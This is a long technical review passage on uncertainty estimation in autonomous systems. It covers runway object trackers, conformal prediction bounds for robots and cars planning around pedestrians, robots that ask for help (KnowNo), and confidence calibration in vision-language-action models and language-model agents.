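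In the Boeing system, a neural network detects possible vehicles in camera images and gives each detection a confidence score. A tracker then combines detections over time and estimates the probability that the object exists. The simplest of the four trackers counts the frames that contain a detection, without using the scores. The other three use a sequential probability ratio test, which combines the evidence frame by frame until it is strong enough to start or end a track.

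The "Naive" tracker treats each confidence score as the probability that the detection is correct. A score of 80% multiplies the odds that the object exists by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so three such detections raise even odds to 64 to 1. If detections with that score are correct only 60% of the time, the factor should be 1.5 and the odds only 3.4 to 1. Both calculations also assume that successive frames are independent, although the same patch of glare could cause false detections in all three.

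The "Regression" and "Histogram" trackers use the average and variance of recent scores. The Histogram tracker looks up how often such values occurred for real and false objects in earlier data, and the Regression tracker estimates this with simple linear models. Both in effect recalibrate the detector.

To derive a requirement for the detector, Deglurkar and colleagues start from a requirement for the whole system:

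P(C(u) > c) < α.

Here u is the system's output, C(u) is the cost of that output, c is the highest acceptable cost and α is the permitted probability of exceeding it. They then divide this probability according to the situation, z, and a variable l that describes how the module's stated uncertainty relates to its actual error:

Σ P(C(u) > c | l, z) × P(l | z) × P(z) < α,

summed over all values of l and z. Recorded data show how common each situation is, which gives P(z). Running the later modules on recorded data gives the first factor, the chance of an unacceptable result for each l and z. The remaining factor, P(l | z), describes the module under study, and the inequality limits the values it may take.

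For the runway system, Deglurkar and colleagues define l as the detector's calibration error on one track and leave out z. The cost is the difference between the tracker's probability that an object exists and an estimate of the correct value, and its limit is 0.4.

Suppose one tracker exceeds the limit on 5% of tracks where the detector is well calibrated and 60% where it is not, and α is 10%. If h is the share of badly calibrated tracks, then

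0.05(1 − h) + 0.60h < 0.10,

so h must be below 9%. A better tracker that exceeds the limit on only 20% of the badly calibrated tracks allows h to reach 33%. The developers can therefore meet the same system requirement by improving either the detector or the tracker.

In data from 12 landing scenarios, the chance of exceeding the limit rose with the detector's calibration error, and it rose more sharply with the Naive tracker than with the Regression or Histogram trackers. This supports the claim that a module's calibration error alone does not determine how well the system works. But the Histogram tracker depends on past data, so a distribution shift could make its corrections wrong. No tracker can recover an object that the detector never reports.

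### One uncertainty measure, different planners

The driving system uses nuScenes data. The Trajectron++ network predicts the path of the nearest road user, a planner chooses a path for the car, and a controller refines the car's path. Deglurkar and colleagues extracted two uncertainty measures from the prediction and scaled both from 0 to 1. Path uncertainty measures the spread around the most likely path, and manoeuvre uncertainty measures how evenly the probability is divided among manoeuvres.

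The ordinary planner ignores both measures and minimises a weighted sum of five costs: collision risk, distance to the goal, position in the lane, direction relative to the lane, and control effort. The "agent-avoiding" planner gives collision risk exponentially more weight as uncertainty rises. The "lane-keeping" planner is meant to trust the prediction less and stay in its lane. With uncertainty σ, it minimises

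σ × (collision + goal) + (lane position + lane direction + effort)/(1 − σ).

Deglurkar and colleagues set σ by hand to several values in each of 12,452 recorded situations and scored the resulting plans on safety cost and overall cost. The safety cost depends on how close the car comes to other road users, and the overall cost is the planner's usual sum of five costs. Both are relative to a plan made with perfect knowledge of the other road user's path.

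With the agent-avoiding planner, higher uncertainty generally improved safety but worsened overall driving, because the car gave other road users more room and followed its lane and goal less closely. A predictor that always gave the maximum uncertainty, and so provided no information, would therefore be the easiest way to meet a requirement on safety alone.

The lane-keeping planner usually worked best at a σ of about 0.5 and worse at either extreme, which its formula helps to explain. Multiplying the whole sum by 1 − σ does not change which path has the lowest cost, but it shows that collision and goal costs have a relative weight of σ(1 − σ). This weight is 0.25 when σ is 0.5, but only 0.09 when σ is 0.1 or 0.9. Even with a perfectly calibrated measure, the planner would therefore give collision risk the same weight under near-certainty as under near-total ignorance, and never more than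 a quarter of its ordinary relative weight.

### How much error the systems tolerate

Deglurkar and colleagues' other method measures robustness. They alter the system's input x by an amount ε and find the set of alterations for which the average cost stays acceptable:

S = {ε : E[C(f(p_ε(x)))] < c}.

Here p_ε(x) is the altered input, f is the whole system and E denotes the average over many inputs. The robustness score is the size of S as a share of all the alterations considered. The researchers cannot test every ε, so they fit a smooth curve or surface to the tested values, with a band of uncertainty around it. They count an alteration as tolerable only if the fit gives at least 90% confidence that the average cost is below c.

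For the runway system, every pixel was made brighter or darker by the same amount, ε, which took 11 values. The limits were an average miss rate of 45% and an average false-positive rate of 11%.

| Tracker | Miss rate, unaltered images | Changes tolerated (misses) | False-positive rate, unaltered images | Changes tolerated (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence scores | 21.7% | 93% | 4.8% | 80% |
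| Naive | 28.6% | 22% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Regression | 22.7% | 77% | 7.5% | 56% |
| Histogram | 20.4% | 82% | 7.9% | 17% |

The Histogram tracker missed the fewest objects, but it produced more false positives than the simple tracker without confidence scores and tolerated fewer changes in brightness. Per 100 real objects, it had 1.3 fewer misses and 3.1 more false positives than the simple tracker. That tradeoff is worthwhile on unaltered images if a miss is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false positive, which seems likely for a vehicle on a runway. The Regression tracker did worse than the simple tracker on all four measures. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest that a more elaborate tracker may be unable to recover when altered images cause the detector itself to fail.

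They also report that the trackers using confidence scores were more robust in locating objects. This evidence is weak because the average location costs of all four trackers were between 0.379 and 0.398, so a limit slightly different from the 0.39 used could have changed the ranking.

The Naive tracker's 0% is puzzling too. Its false-positive rate on unaltered images was well below 11%, so at least those images should have counted as tolerable. The 90% confidence requirement may explain the result if the fitted curve had a wide uncertainty band.

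For the driving system, the researchers changed the last recorded acceleration and steering rate of the other road user. The table gives costs in hundredths, and a negative cost means that a plan did better than the plan with perfect knowledge.

| Planner and uncertainty measure | Overall cost | Errors tolerated (overall) | Safety cost | Errors tolerated (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, none | 1.44 | 9% | 0.46 | 4% |
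| Agent-avoiding, path | −0.76 | 0% | 0.38 | 4% |
| Agent-avoiding, manoeuvre | 2.90 | 8% | −2.63 | 7% |
| Lane-keeping, path | −0.49 | 100% | 7.77 | 0% |
| Lane-keeping, manoeuvre | −0.19 | 100% | 8.28 | 0% |

For each of the two costs, overall driving and safety, at least one design that used uncertainty beat the ordinary planner in both performance and robustness, but no design did so for both costs. The lane-keeping planner tolerated every tested error on the overall cost but none on the safety cost. The agent-avoiding planner with path uncertainty had the best overall cost but no tolerance for errors. With manoeuvre uncertainty instead, the same planner had the worst overall cost and the best safety cost.

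These reversals are good evidence that engineers should evaluate an uncertainty measure together with the planner that uses it, but the average differences in safety are small. If the distances are in metres, the best design kept the car about 3 centimetres further from others than the ordinary planner did.

The tolerated errors also revealed a weakness in the predictor. The overall cost was lower for steering errors in one direction than in the other. Trajectron++ predicted paths more accurately in the first direction, perhaps because of a bias in its training data, and those paths were also less likely to cross the car's route. Developers can use such results to decide what data to collect next.

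### What the analysis leaves out

The method assumes that a module always gives the same output for the same input, which is not true of dropout sampling unless engineers fix its random choices. The method also scores each driving plan once, without letting the car's action change what the sensors detect next. A real car that slows down may get a clearer view that reduces its uncertainty, as in the example of the delivery van and the bin. It may also brake and accelerate repeatedly as its uncertainty changes. Only closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions affect its later inputs, can show either effect.

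Testing one alteration of the driving data took about 15 minutes, so the 35 alterations used to map the two kinds of error would take almost nine hours. Mapping more kinds of error at once would take far longer. For the runway system, Deglurkar and colleagues had only 12 scenarios. If a system passed 12 independent scenarios without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. Data on this scale therefore cannot confirm the very small α that a landing aid would need.

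The robustness score depends on which alterations the engineers choose. Adding the same brightness to every pixel does not reproduce glare, rain on a lens or the headlights and shadows of a night scene. The score also weights every alteration equally, so tolerating a very rare extreme raises it as much as tolerating ordinary dusk. Weighting each alteration by how often it occurs would fix this, but engineers usually don't know those frequencies for unfamiliar conditions.

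## Planning around people with error bounds on their predicted paths

The Trajectron++ forecaster in the nuScenes tests estimated its own uncertainty. Conformal prediction instead bounds a network's next error using its errors on recordings that were not used to train it. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to steer a simulated robot and a simulated car among pedestrians. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be at each future time step, conformal prediction draws a circle around each predicted position, and the planner keeps the vehicle a set distance from the circles.

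### From past errors to a radius

Suppose engineers have recorded nine people crossing a yard. For each recording, the network predicts where the person will be one second later, and the engineers measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions. Sorted by size, the nine errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.5 metres.

To cover the next person's error with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the engineers rank the errors from smallest to largest and set the radius to the one with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where n is the number of recordings and the brackets mean rounding up. With δ = 0.2 the radius is the eighth error, 0.8 metres, and with δ = 0.1 it is the ninth, 1.5 metres. With δ = 0.05 the rank is ten, so nine recordings are too few to guarantee this coverage with a finite radius.

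The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the n recorded errors and the new one would not change their joint probability distribution. Errors from independent encounters under the same conditions are exchangeable. Let k be the rank from the formula and C the recorded error with that rank. We can ignore ties because they can only make the bound more likely to hold.

1. Because the n + 1 errors are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among them, from 1 to n + 1.
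2. The new error is at most C exactly when it is one of the k smallest of the n + 1 errors.
3. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − δ because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − δ).

*Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which applies the rule to a robot that balances on a ball, notes that the argument relies only on the rank being uniform. It therefore holds for any network and any distribution of errors, without the overbounding that satellite navigation needs, though a poor network gets a large radius. The same rule can also produce a set of possible answers, such as the likely meanings of an instruction, instead of a circle.

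Successive errors along one path are not exchangeable, because a person who has just strayed from the predicted path will probably still be off it a moment later. Lindemann and colleagues therefore treat each whole recording as one calibration example and compare errors at the same time step across recordings.

### Planning with the radius

The radius enters a model predictive controller, a planner that repeats four steps:

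1. It observes the vehicle's state and the positions of the people nearby.
2. It obtains predicted positions for a fixed number of future time steps.
3. It finds the cheapest sequence of steering and acceleration commands that keeps the vehicle far enough from every predicted position.
4. It carries out only the first command, then starts again with new observations.

"Far enough" means the required safety distance plus the radius for that time step. If the safety distance is 0.5 metres and the radius is 0.8, the planned position must be at least 1.3 metres from the predicted one. When the prediction is wrong by no more than 0.8 metres, the person is still at least 0.5 metres away. Lindemann and colleagues use the largest error among the pedestrians in a scene as that scene's error, so one radius covers everyone.

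Since the vehicle executes only the first command of each plan, the safety proof depends only on the radii for one step ahead. The larger circles for later steps still matter in practice because they keep the vehicle away from places where it might soon have no safe command left. The proof also assumes that the planner finds a permitted plan at every step and that the vehicle's movements do not change how people walk.

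### The cost of a guarantee over time

If a radius covers 95% of errors at each step, an error will probably exceed it at some point during a long trip. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the allowed failure probability, δ, equally among the steps. By the union bound, the chance that at least one step fails is no more than the sum of the steps' separate chances of failure. With δ = 0.05 and 20 steps, each step is allowed a failure probability of 0.0025.

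The formula gives a usable rank only if n is at least 1/0.0025 − 1 = 399. With 399 recordings, the rank is ⌈400 × 0.9975⌉ = 399, so the radius is the largest error the engineers saw, and a single unusual recording can determine the radius. In general, T steps require at least T/δ − 1 recordings, each as long as the whole trip.

| Trip | Steps | Recordings needed, δ = 0.05 | Recordings needed, δ = 0.001 |
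|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds, 8 steps per second | 20 | 399 | 19,999 |
| 30 seconds, 2 steps per second | 60 | 1,199 | 59,999 |
| 1 hour, 2 steps per second | 7,200 | 143,999 | 7,199,999 |

A δ of 0.05 also gives weak protection for so short a trip. If a robot came too close to someone in 5% of 2.5-second trips, with each trip independent of the others, it would do so at least once in 71% of minutes.

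### The original simulations

In the first test, three simulated pedestrians moved according to ORCA, a standard model of how people avoid one another. The test used 2,000 paths for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing, with δ = 0.05 and 20 steps of an eighth of a second. In 498 of the 500 test cases, every pedestrian stayed inside the circles at all 20 steps.

That is 99.6% coverage where the guarantee required 95%, which suggests that the circles were larger than necessary. With 2,000 calibration paths, each radius was the fifth-largest error at its step. About 25 of the 500 paths would have left a circle if misses at different steps never occurred on the same path, but only about one would have if they always did. The observed count of two is close to what full overlap would produce, and the union bound does not account for overlap.

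Replanning shortened the robot's route. The planner minimised a sum of squared speeds, which also serves as a proxy for distance. This sum averaged 367 with replanning and 414 when the robot followed its first plan to the end.

The second test put a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car replanned twice a second for 30 seconds, looking five seconds ahead. In one of 100 runs, it came closer to a pedestrian than the safety distance allowed. That result is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 4.7%, just below the 5% target.

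This result is encouraging but does not test the theorem directly, because three of the team's choices weaken the formal guarantee. The trip had 60 steps, but the team had only 1,500 calibration paths and divided δ by 30, so the union bound for the whole trip is 10%. For each number of steps ahead, they used the smallest of the radii calculated at different times. They also let the planner violate the safety constraint at a penalty so that it would always return a plan.

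### Tighter circles and ellipses

Several later methods avoid the union bound by giving each path a single score. In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023), Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues multiply the error at each step by a weight and use the largest result as the path's score. They apply the ranking rule once, to these scores, and divide the resulting bound by each step's weight to get the radius for that step.

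The weights matter because errors grow with time. Suppose errors are typically 0.1 metres at the first step and 1 metre at the last. With equal weights, the last step largely determines the score, and a bound of 2 metres would apply even to the first step. With weights of 10 for the first step and 1 for the last, a bound of 2 gives radii of 0.2 metres at the first step and 2 metres at the last. The weights come from a separate set of recordings, because choosing them on the calibration data would break exchangeability.

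In 100 random splits of simulated pedestrian data, with a target of 95%, this method covered an average of 95.6% of whole paths and the union bound covered 99.5%. This method's circles were also much smaller. Because each path has only one score, δ = 0.05 needs only 19 calibration paths for any number of steps, plus those used to choose the weights. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses the same kind of score for errors in a learned model of a system's dynamics.

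A circle is also larger than necessary when errors are mostly in one direction, for example when the network predicts someone's heading well but their speed badly. An ellipse that extends 1 metre forwards and backwards along the path and 0.4 metres to each side has 60% less area than a circle with a radius of 1 metre. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) estimates the shape of such ellipses from recent prediction errors for each person and adjusts their size as the robot moves. In simulation, the ellipses had 60% less area than adaptive circles, and their coverage was 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points higher.

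They then trained a robot to move among 20 simulated people in an area 12 metres square. When the crowd moved in ways that were not in the training, such as crossing or merging streams, the robot's collision rate was 5.4 to 6.6 points lower than with the best earlier methods. The trained software also ran on a physical robot without further tuning.

### Updating the radius during use

A radius from old recordings can be wrong as soon as conditions change. Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts it after each observation. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, brought the method into a model predictive controller. In place of a fixed δ they use a working value δₜ and update it by

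δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The planner takes the radius from its own past errors in the current encounter, so it needs no earlier recordings.

With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.03, each covered prediction raises δₜ by 0.0015, which shrinks the radius slightly, and each miss lowers δₜ by 0.0285. If δₜ starts at 0.05, two misses in a row make it negative, and the formula then gives an infinite radius. Dixit and colleagues cap the radius at the furthest distance the obstacle could physically have moved.

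The guarantee no longer requires exchangeability, but it applies only to an average over time. Over T steps, the expected share of misses is at most δ + (δ₀ + γ)/(Tγ), where δ₀ is the starting value. For 600 steps, or 30 seconds at 20 updates per second, the bound is 5.4%, or about 32 misses. These could all occur just as people change direction, when a correct radius matters most.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) objects to adaptive methods for this reason. Its planner observes a condition such as traffic density and uses a generative model to produce artificial calibration paths for that condition. It then enlarges the radius to allow for differences between the artificial paths and real ones. This restores a guarantee for the whole trip if the differences are no larger than the allowance, which engineers have to choose. The tests used the ORCA simulator.

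### People react to the robot

Pedestrians who wait for a slow car may step back from a fast one, so paths recorded around one planner may not describe behaviour around another. A new planner's caution can itself cause this distribution shift. Lindemann and colleagues assumed that this shift would not occur, arguing that a car driving conservatively would hardly affect how people walk.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) tested the assumption with simulated vehicles that avoid one another. They calibrated one planner once, on 1,000 encounters. They recalibrated a second in four rounds of 250, each time using behaviour recorded while it used its latest radii. For a third, they also retrained the prediction network in each round.

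| | Calibrated once | Recalibrated | Recalibrated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles: errors outside the radius (15% allowed) | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Two vehicles: reached the goal without a collision | 90.5% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles: errors outside the radius (10% allowed) | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |
| Three vehicles: reached the goal without a collision | 88.5% | 87.5% | 97.0% |

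A single calibration thus made the radii too large with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, all using conformal prediction, it made the radii far too small. Recalibration helped in both cases, but without retraining it slightly exceeded the 10% limit, and its radii began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. Their guarantee applies only once the radii stop changing.

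Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim to keep every round safe. They start with a radius large enough to be safe and measure errors while the vehicle follows the resulting plan. Before changing the plan, they add a margin for how much people could react to the change. If the measured radius q is smaller than the current radius r, the next one is

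(q + κr)/(1 + κ),

where κ combines how strongly people respond to a new plan and how strongly the plan responds to a new radius. In a simulation with small drones, r began at 8 metres, q was about 1.3 and κ was 0.6, which gave a next radius of 3.8 metres. After five rounds it was about 1 metre.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, with a 90% coverage target, this method maintained its coverage as the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres. Coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds with recalibration that omitted the margin, and it also ended near zero with a single calibration. The drone test was less informative because no method caused a collision. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so they probably reacted little to changes in the plan.

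This is the most complete answer to the objection, but it requires a reliable limit on human reactions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues can estimate that limit from data, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the estimate. They also ran the car's encounter 1,000 times per round, which is easy in simulation but not on a street. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) recalibrates on simulated people who respond to the robot's latest plan. This avoids collecting data on the street, but makes the radius depend on how realistic the simulated people are.

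### Coverage in rare, dangerous situations

Conformal coverage is an average over encounters. Suppose someone suddenly starts to run in 20 of 1,000 encounters. A radius that covers 950 of the 1,000 prediction errors could miss all 20 runners and 30 of the other people, and the 95% guarantee would still hold.

Engineers could calibrate separately for runners. With 20 steps and δ = 0.05, the union bound would require 399 recordings of runners, which would take about 20,000 encounters to collect at this rate. The robot would also have to recognise runners before they ran. A person whom the detector misses has no predicted path and therefore no circle.

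The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples. With exactly 399 recordings and an allowed failure rate of 0.25% per step, there is a 37% chance that the true rate at a given step exceeds 0.25%, and a 2% chance that it exceeds 1%. Binny and Dixit correct for this by choosing the rank so that the coverage holds with 99% confidence for the sample they collected. This correction does not protect against rare situations.

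In the crowd study with ellipses, Li and colleagues addressed rare events through training. They scored each run on its collisions and near misses, and set the strength of the safety penalty from the average score of the worst 5% of runs. If 95 runs score 0 and five score 20 each, the overall average is 1, but the average of the worst 5% is 20. This makes training sensitive to the robot's worst encounters, but it gives no coverage guarantee for them and cannot account for events that never occurred in training.

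### When no path is permitted

Large circles can also leave a robot with nowhere to go, which researchers call the freezing robot problem. Suppose a person is walking towards a robot along the middle of a corridor 3 metres wide. If the robot's centre must stay 0.3 metres from the wall, it can pass at most 1.2 metres from the person's predicted path. If the robot must also stay 0.5 metres outside the circle, a radius of 0.7 metres leaves just enough room to pass, but a radius of 0.8 metres blocks the corridor.

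Dixit and colleagues met this problem when they simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee. Their adaptive planner found permitted plans in only 81% to 84% of runs, compared with about 97% for a planner that assumed normally distributed errors. They attributed the failures to sudden jumps in the radius when γ was too large. When the adaptive planner found permitted plans, it avoided the frisbee at least 99% of the time and flew closer to it, with fewer unnecessary detours. The safety theorem assumes a permitted plan at every step, so it did not apply to the remaining 16% to 19% of runs.

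*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) gradually relaxes the constraints as new prediction regions arrive, so a planner that starts with a feasible plan will still have one later. This does not help if no feasible plan exists at the start, such as when a robot faces a blocked corridor.

The planner in *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) first treats the circles as penalties, so it always produces a plan, and then checks that plan against the full radii. If the plan fails, the robot checks a short list of alternatives, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If none passes, it brakes and records that it had no certified action. The share of steps at which the robot is too close to someone is then at most the sum of δ, a term that shrinks over time, the share of steps with an untracked person, and the share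 with no certified action. Guo and colleagues do not report how often those last two events occurred, so the size of the bound in a real crowd is unknown.

With eight simulated people walking towards the robot, an adaptive planner of the kind Dixit and colleagues proposed took 102 seconds on average and never reached the goal within the time limit. CoCoNav took 39 seconds on average and succeeded in nine of ten runs. With 12 people, CoCoNav reached the goal in at least 80% of runs in each of three crowd patterns and collided in at most 10%. Each figure comes from only ten runs, so the true collision rates could be much higher. Success meant only reaching the goal in time, so a run with a collision could still count as a success.

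The team also ran CoCoNav on a four-legged robot with a camera and lidar, but gave no success or collision rates for those trials. The calibration covers errors in the predicted paths, but not errors in locating the people and the robot. Braking is not always safe, because a person may walk into a stopped robot. The software certifies a stop only if the robot would remain clear of everyone's circles.

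## Robots that ask for help when unsure what to do

A household robot may be uncertain about what its user wants, whereas the planners in the last section had a fixed goal and were uncertain about how people would move. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) proposed a method for this problem called KnowNo. A language model lists possible next actions, conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones, and the robot asks a person to choose if more than one remains.

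### One instruction, step by step

Suppose a user tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The user means the plastic one, and the metal one could start a fire. KnowNo works in five steps:

1. A vision system turns the scene into text, such as a list of the objects on the counter.
2. The language model reads this text, the instruction and a few worked examples, and writes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and labels them A to E in random order.
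3. The software asks the model which option is correct and records the probability it gives to each letter. These probabilities are the scores.
4. It keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose from the set, and the person stops the robot if the right action is not there.

The model scores the letter that labels each action, not the sentence that describes it, because a sentence's probability depends on its length, so a short wrong action could score higher than a long right one. In a simulation where instructions were vague about numbers, scoring whole sentences raised the share of instructions that needed help from 79% to 100%.

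Engineers set the threshold using calibration instructions with known answers. For each one, they record the score the model gave the right option, then apply the ranking rule from the last section to one minus that score. Suppose there are 19 instructions, and the five lowest scores for the right option are 0.04, 0.12, 0.22, 0.35 and 0.45. For a success target of 85%, the rank is 0.85 × 20 = 17, so the threshold must keep the right option in 17 of the 19 cases. The threshold is therefore the third-lowest score, 0.22.

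Now suppose the model gives 0.56 to putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, 0.28 to putting the metal bowl in it, 0.07 to putting the plastic bowl beside it, 0.06 to an unlisted option and 0.03 to putting the metal bowl beside it.

| Success target | Threshold | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.45 | Plastic bowl in microwave | Acts |
| 85% | 0.22 | Plastic or metal bowl in microwave | Asks which bowl |
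| 95% | 0.04 | All except metal bowl beside microwave | Asks, offering four options |

A simpler rule treats the scores as true probabilities and adds options, from the highest score down, until their scores sum to at least the target. With this rule, the robot would ask about the bowls even at a 75% target, because the top score of 0.56 is below it. At 85%, it would also ask about an instruction whose top two options score 0.80 and 0.10, whereas with KnowNo it would act. If the model is overconfident, the simpler rule can instead make the robot ask too rarely.

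For a task with several steps, KnowNo assigns each calibration task the lowest score that the right action received at any step. One threshold then covers the whole task, so KnowNo doesn't need the union bound that enlarged the circles around pedestrians.

### Simulated and physical tests

Ren and colleagues calibrated each test on 400 scenarios, which took 1.5 hours to label for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones. In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls, following instructions that were vague about an object's name ("receptacle" for a bowl), a number ("a few blocks") or a position ("next to the green bowl"). With a target of 85% and 200 trials per method in each setting, KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. It asked for help with 18% of the instructions with vague names, 79% of those with vague numbers and 69% of those with vague positions.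 At some success levels, it needed up to 24% less help than the simple rule.

An ensemble of 20 prompts also did well at some targets, but it needed 20 times the computation. In some scenarios, none of the prompts led the model to the right option.

In the first of two main tests on physical robots, an arm sorted three toy foods onto plates according to a person's tastes, but the instructions revealed only some of them. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored and threw away items. To compare how often KnowNo and the simple rule asked for help, the researchers adjusted the rule's target until it chose the right plan as often as KnowNo did.

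| Test and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| Sorting, simple rule | 58% | 76% | 72% | 100% of trials |
| Sorting, never asking | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, simple rule | 76% | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, never asking | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

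Asking for help clearly improved the plans. In the kitchen, it raised the share of correct plans by 25 percentage points, but the robot asked in 67% of trials, or between two and three questions for each additional correct plan. The sorting result comes from only 50 trials, so the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 84%, which is consistent with the 75% target but does not confirm that the robot met it.

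As with the circles around pedestrians, the guarantee does not depend on a good model. GPT-3.5, an older language model, favoured the letters D and E over A and B. With this model, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time in the kitchen scenarios, but it asked for help in 86% of them.

The guarantee also holds only on average, so the robot can still make some confident guesses. In one kitchen scenario, the user asked the robot to put "the soda" in "the drawer" when there were two sodas and two drawers. KnowNo kept only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be right. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the language model's bias towards top drawers. If the user had meant the middle drawer, the robot would have had the same information and would presumably have used the wrong drawer without asking.

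### Whether the robot can carry out the plan

KnowNo chose the right plan in 87% of the kitchen trials but completed the task in only 76%. The robot's movements succeeded about 86% of the time, which roughly accounts for the gap (0.87 × 0.86 ≈ 0.75). KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop this assumption. Their robot generates ten possible movement sequences and predicts the outcome of each with a learned simulation. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, describes these outcomes and scores them against the instruction, along with the option "none of the above". If one movement sequence remains after calibration, the robot executes it. If several options remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide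 the arm by remote control and learns from the correction.

Their calibration also addresses the drawer problem. It uses the lowest score among all acceptable options, so the set should include every plausible reading of the instruction, whereas KnowNo's set only has to include the one the user had in mind.

In one test, the robot had to place a cup in one of two bins, following 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. An earlier method that used the vision-language model without calibration raised success by 45 points for clear instructions but only 15 for ambiguous ones. Asking questions added another 15 points for the ambiguous ones, or only three of the 20 trials. With questions, people had to intervene in 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement within an ensemble triggered requests for help. Yuan and colleagues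 counted each question as a single step of intervention, which favours their method. The guarantee also assumes the descriptions match what the movements would really do, so it does not cover a slip that the learned simulation fails to predict.

### Confidence while the robot is moving

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, without first listing options. Some of these models choose each movement from a fixed set of tokens, so engineers can use the probabilities of the chosen tokens as a confidence score. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how well such scores predicted success in simulated tabletop tasks. In all six combinations of model and task they tracked over time, calibration improved until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or worsened. The score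 reflects confidence in the next movement, so it can stay high after a failure the robot cannot undo, such as knocking over a bottle.

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the chance of success from how closely the model's internal features resemble those seen at the same stage of successful demonstrations. In simulation, its calibration error was 0.062. A predictor that always gave the average success rate had a lower error of 0.017, but it would not help a robot decide when to ask for help, because it gives every attempt the same confidence.

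The AUROC is a better measure for that purpose. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The constant predictor scored 0.5 and VLAConf scored 0.88.

Huang and colleagues then let a more expert controller take over briefly in the 10% of 300 simulated attempts that VLAConf rated riskiest. These 30 interventions raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%, a gain of 18 successes. Helping in a random 9% of attempts raised it only to 89.7%, and helping in 30% also raised it less, to 92.0%. However, the researchers chose the riskiest attempts using complete recordings, which a working robot would not have. In 151 attempts on a physical robot, the average calibration error was 0.10. It was highest, at 0.16, for folding towels, where the robot succeeded half the time.

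An alarm is most useful before the robot fails. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, marked when each failed attempt went wrong and found that training the failure detector on the part before that moment improved early detection. They chose the alarm threshold to limit both false alarms and failures detected too late or not at all. On tasks included in the calibration data, both limits held in every run where their statistical test approved a threshold. On tasks absent from that data, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of such runs, compared with at most 21% for earlier methods. This is a large improvement, but it does not guarantee that the limit will hold on new tasks.

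*INSIGHT* (2025) uses changes in token uncertainty during a task to learn when to ask for help. The paper found that detailed labels produced the most reliable help requests and that conformal prediction was useful mainly as a baseline.

### Language-model agents on long tasks

Researchers have tested confidence estimates more extensively in language-model agents that write software or search the web than in robots. These agents carry out tasks with dozens of steps and, as with predicted paths, good calibration at each step does not guarantee good calibration over the whole task. An agent that is correctly 95% confident at each of ten steps could complete the whole task anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time, depending on how often its errors occur in the same attempts.

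In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that errors in real agent runs were linked. Averaging over all stages of a run hid overconfidence that appeared only late. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

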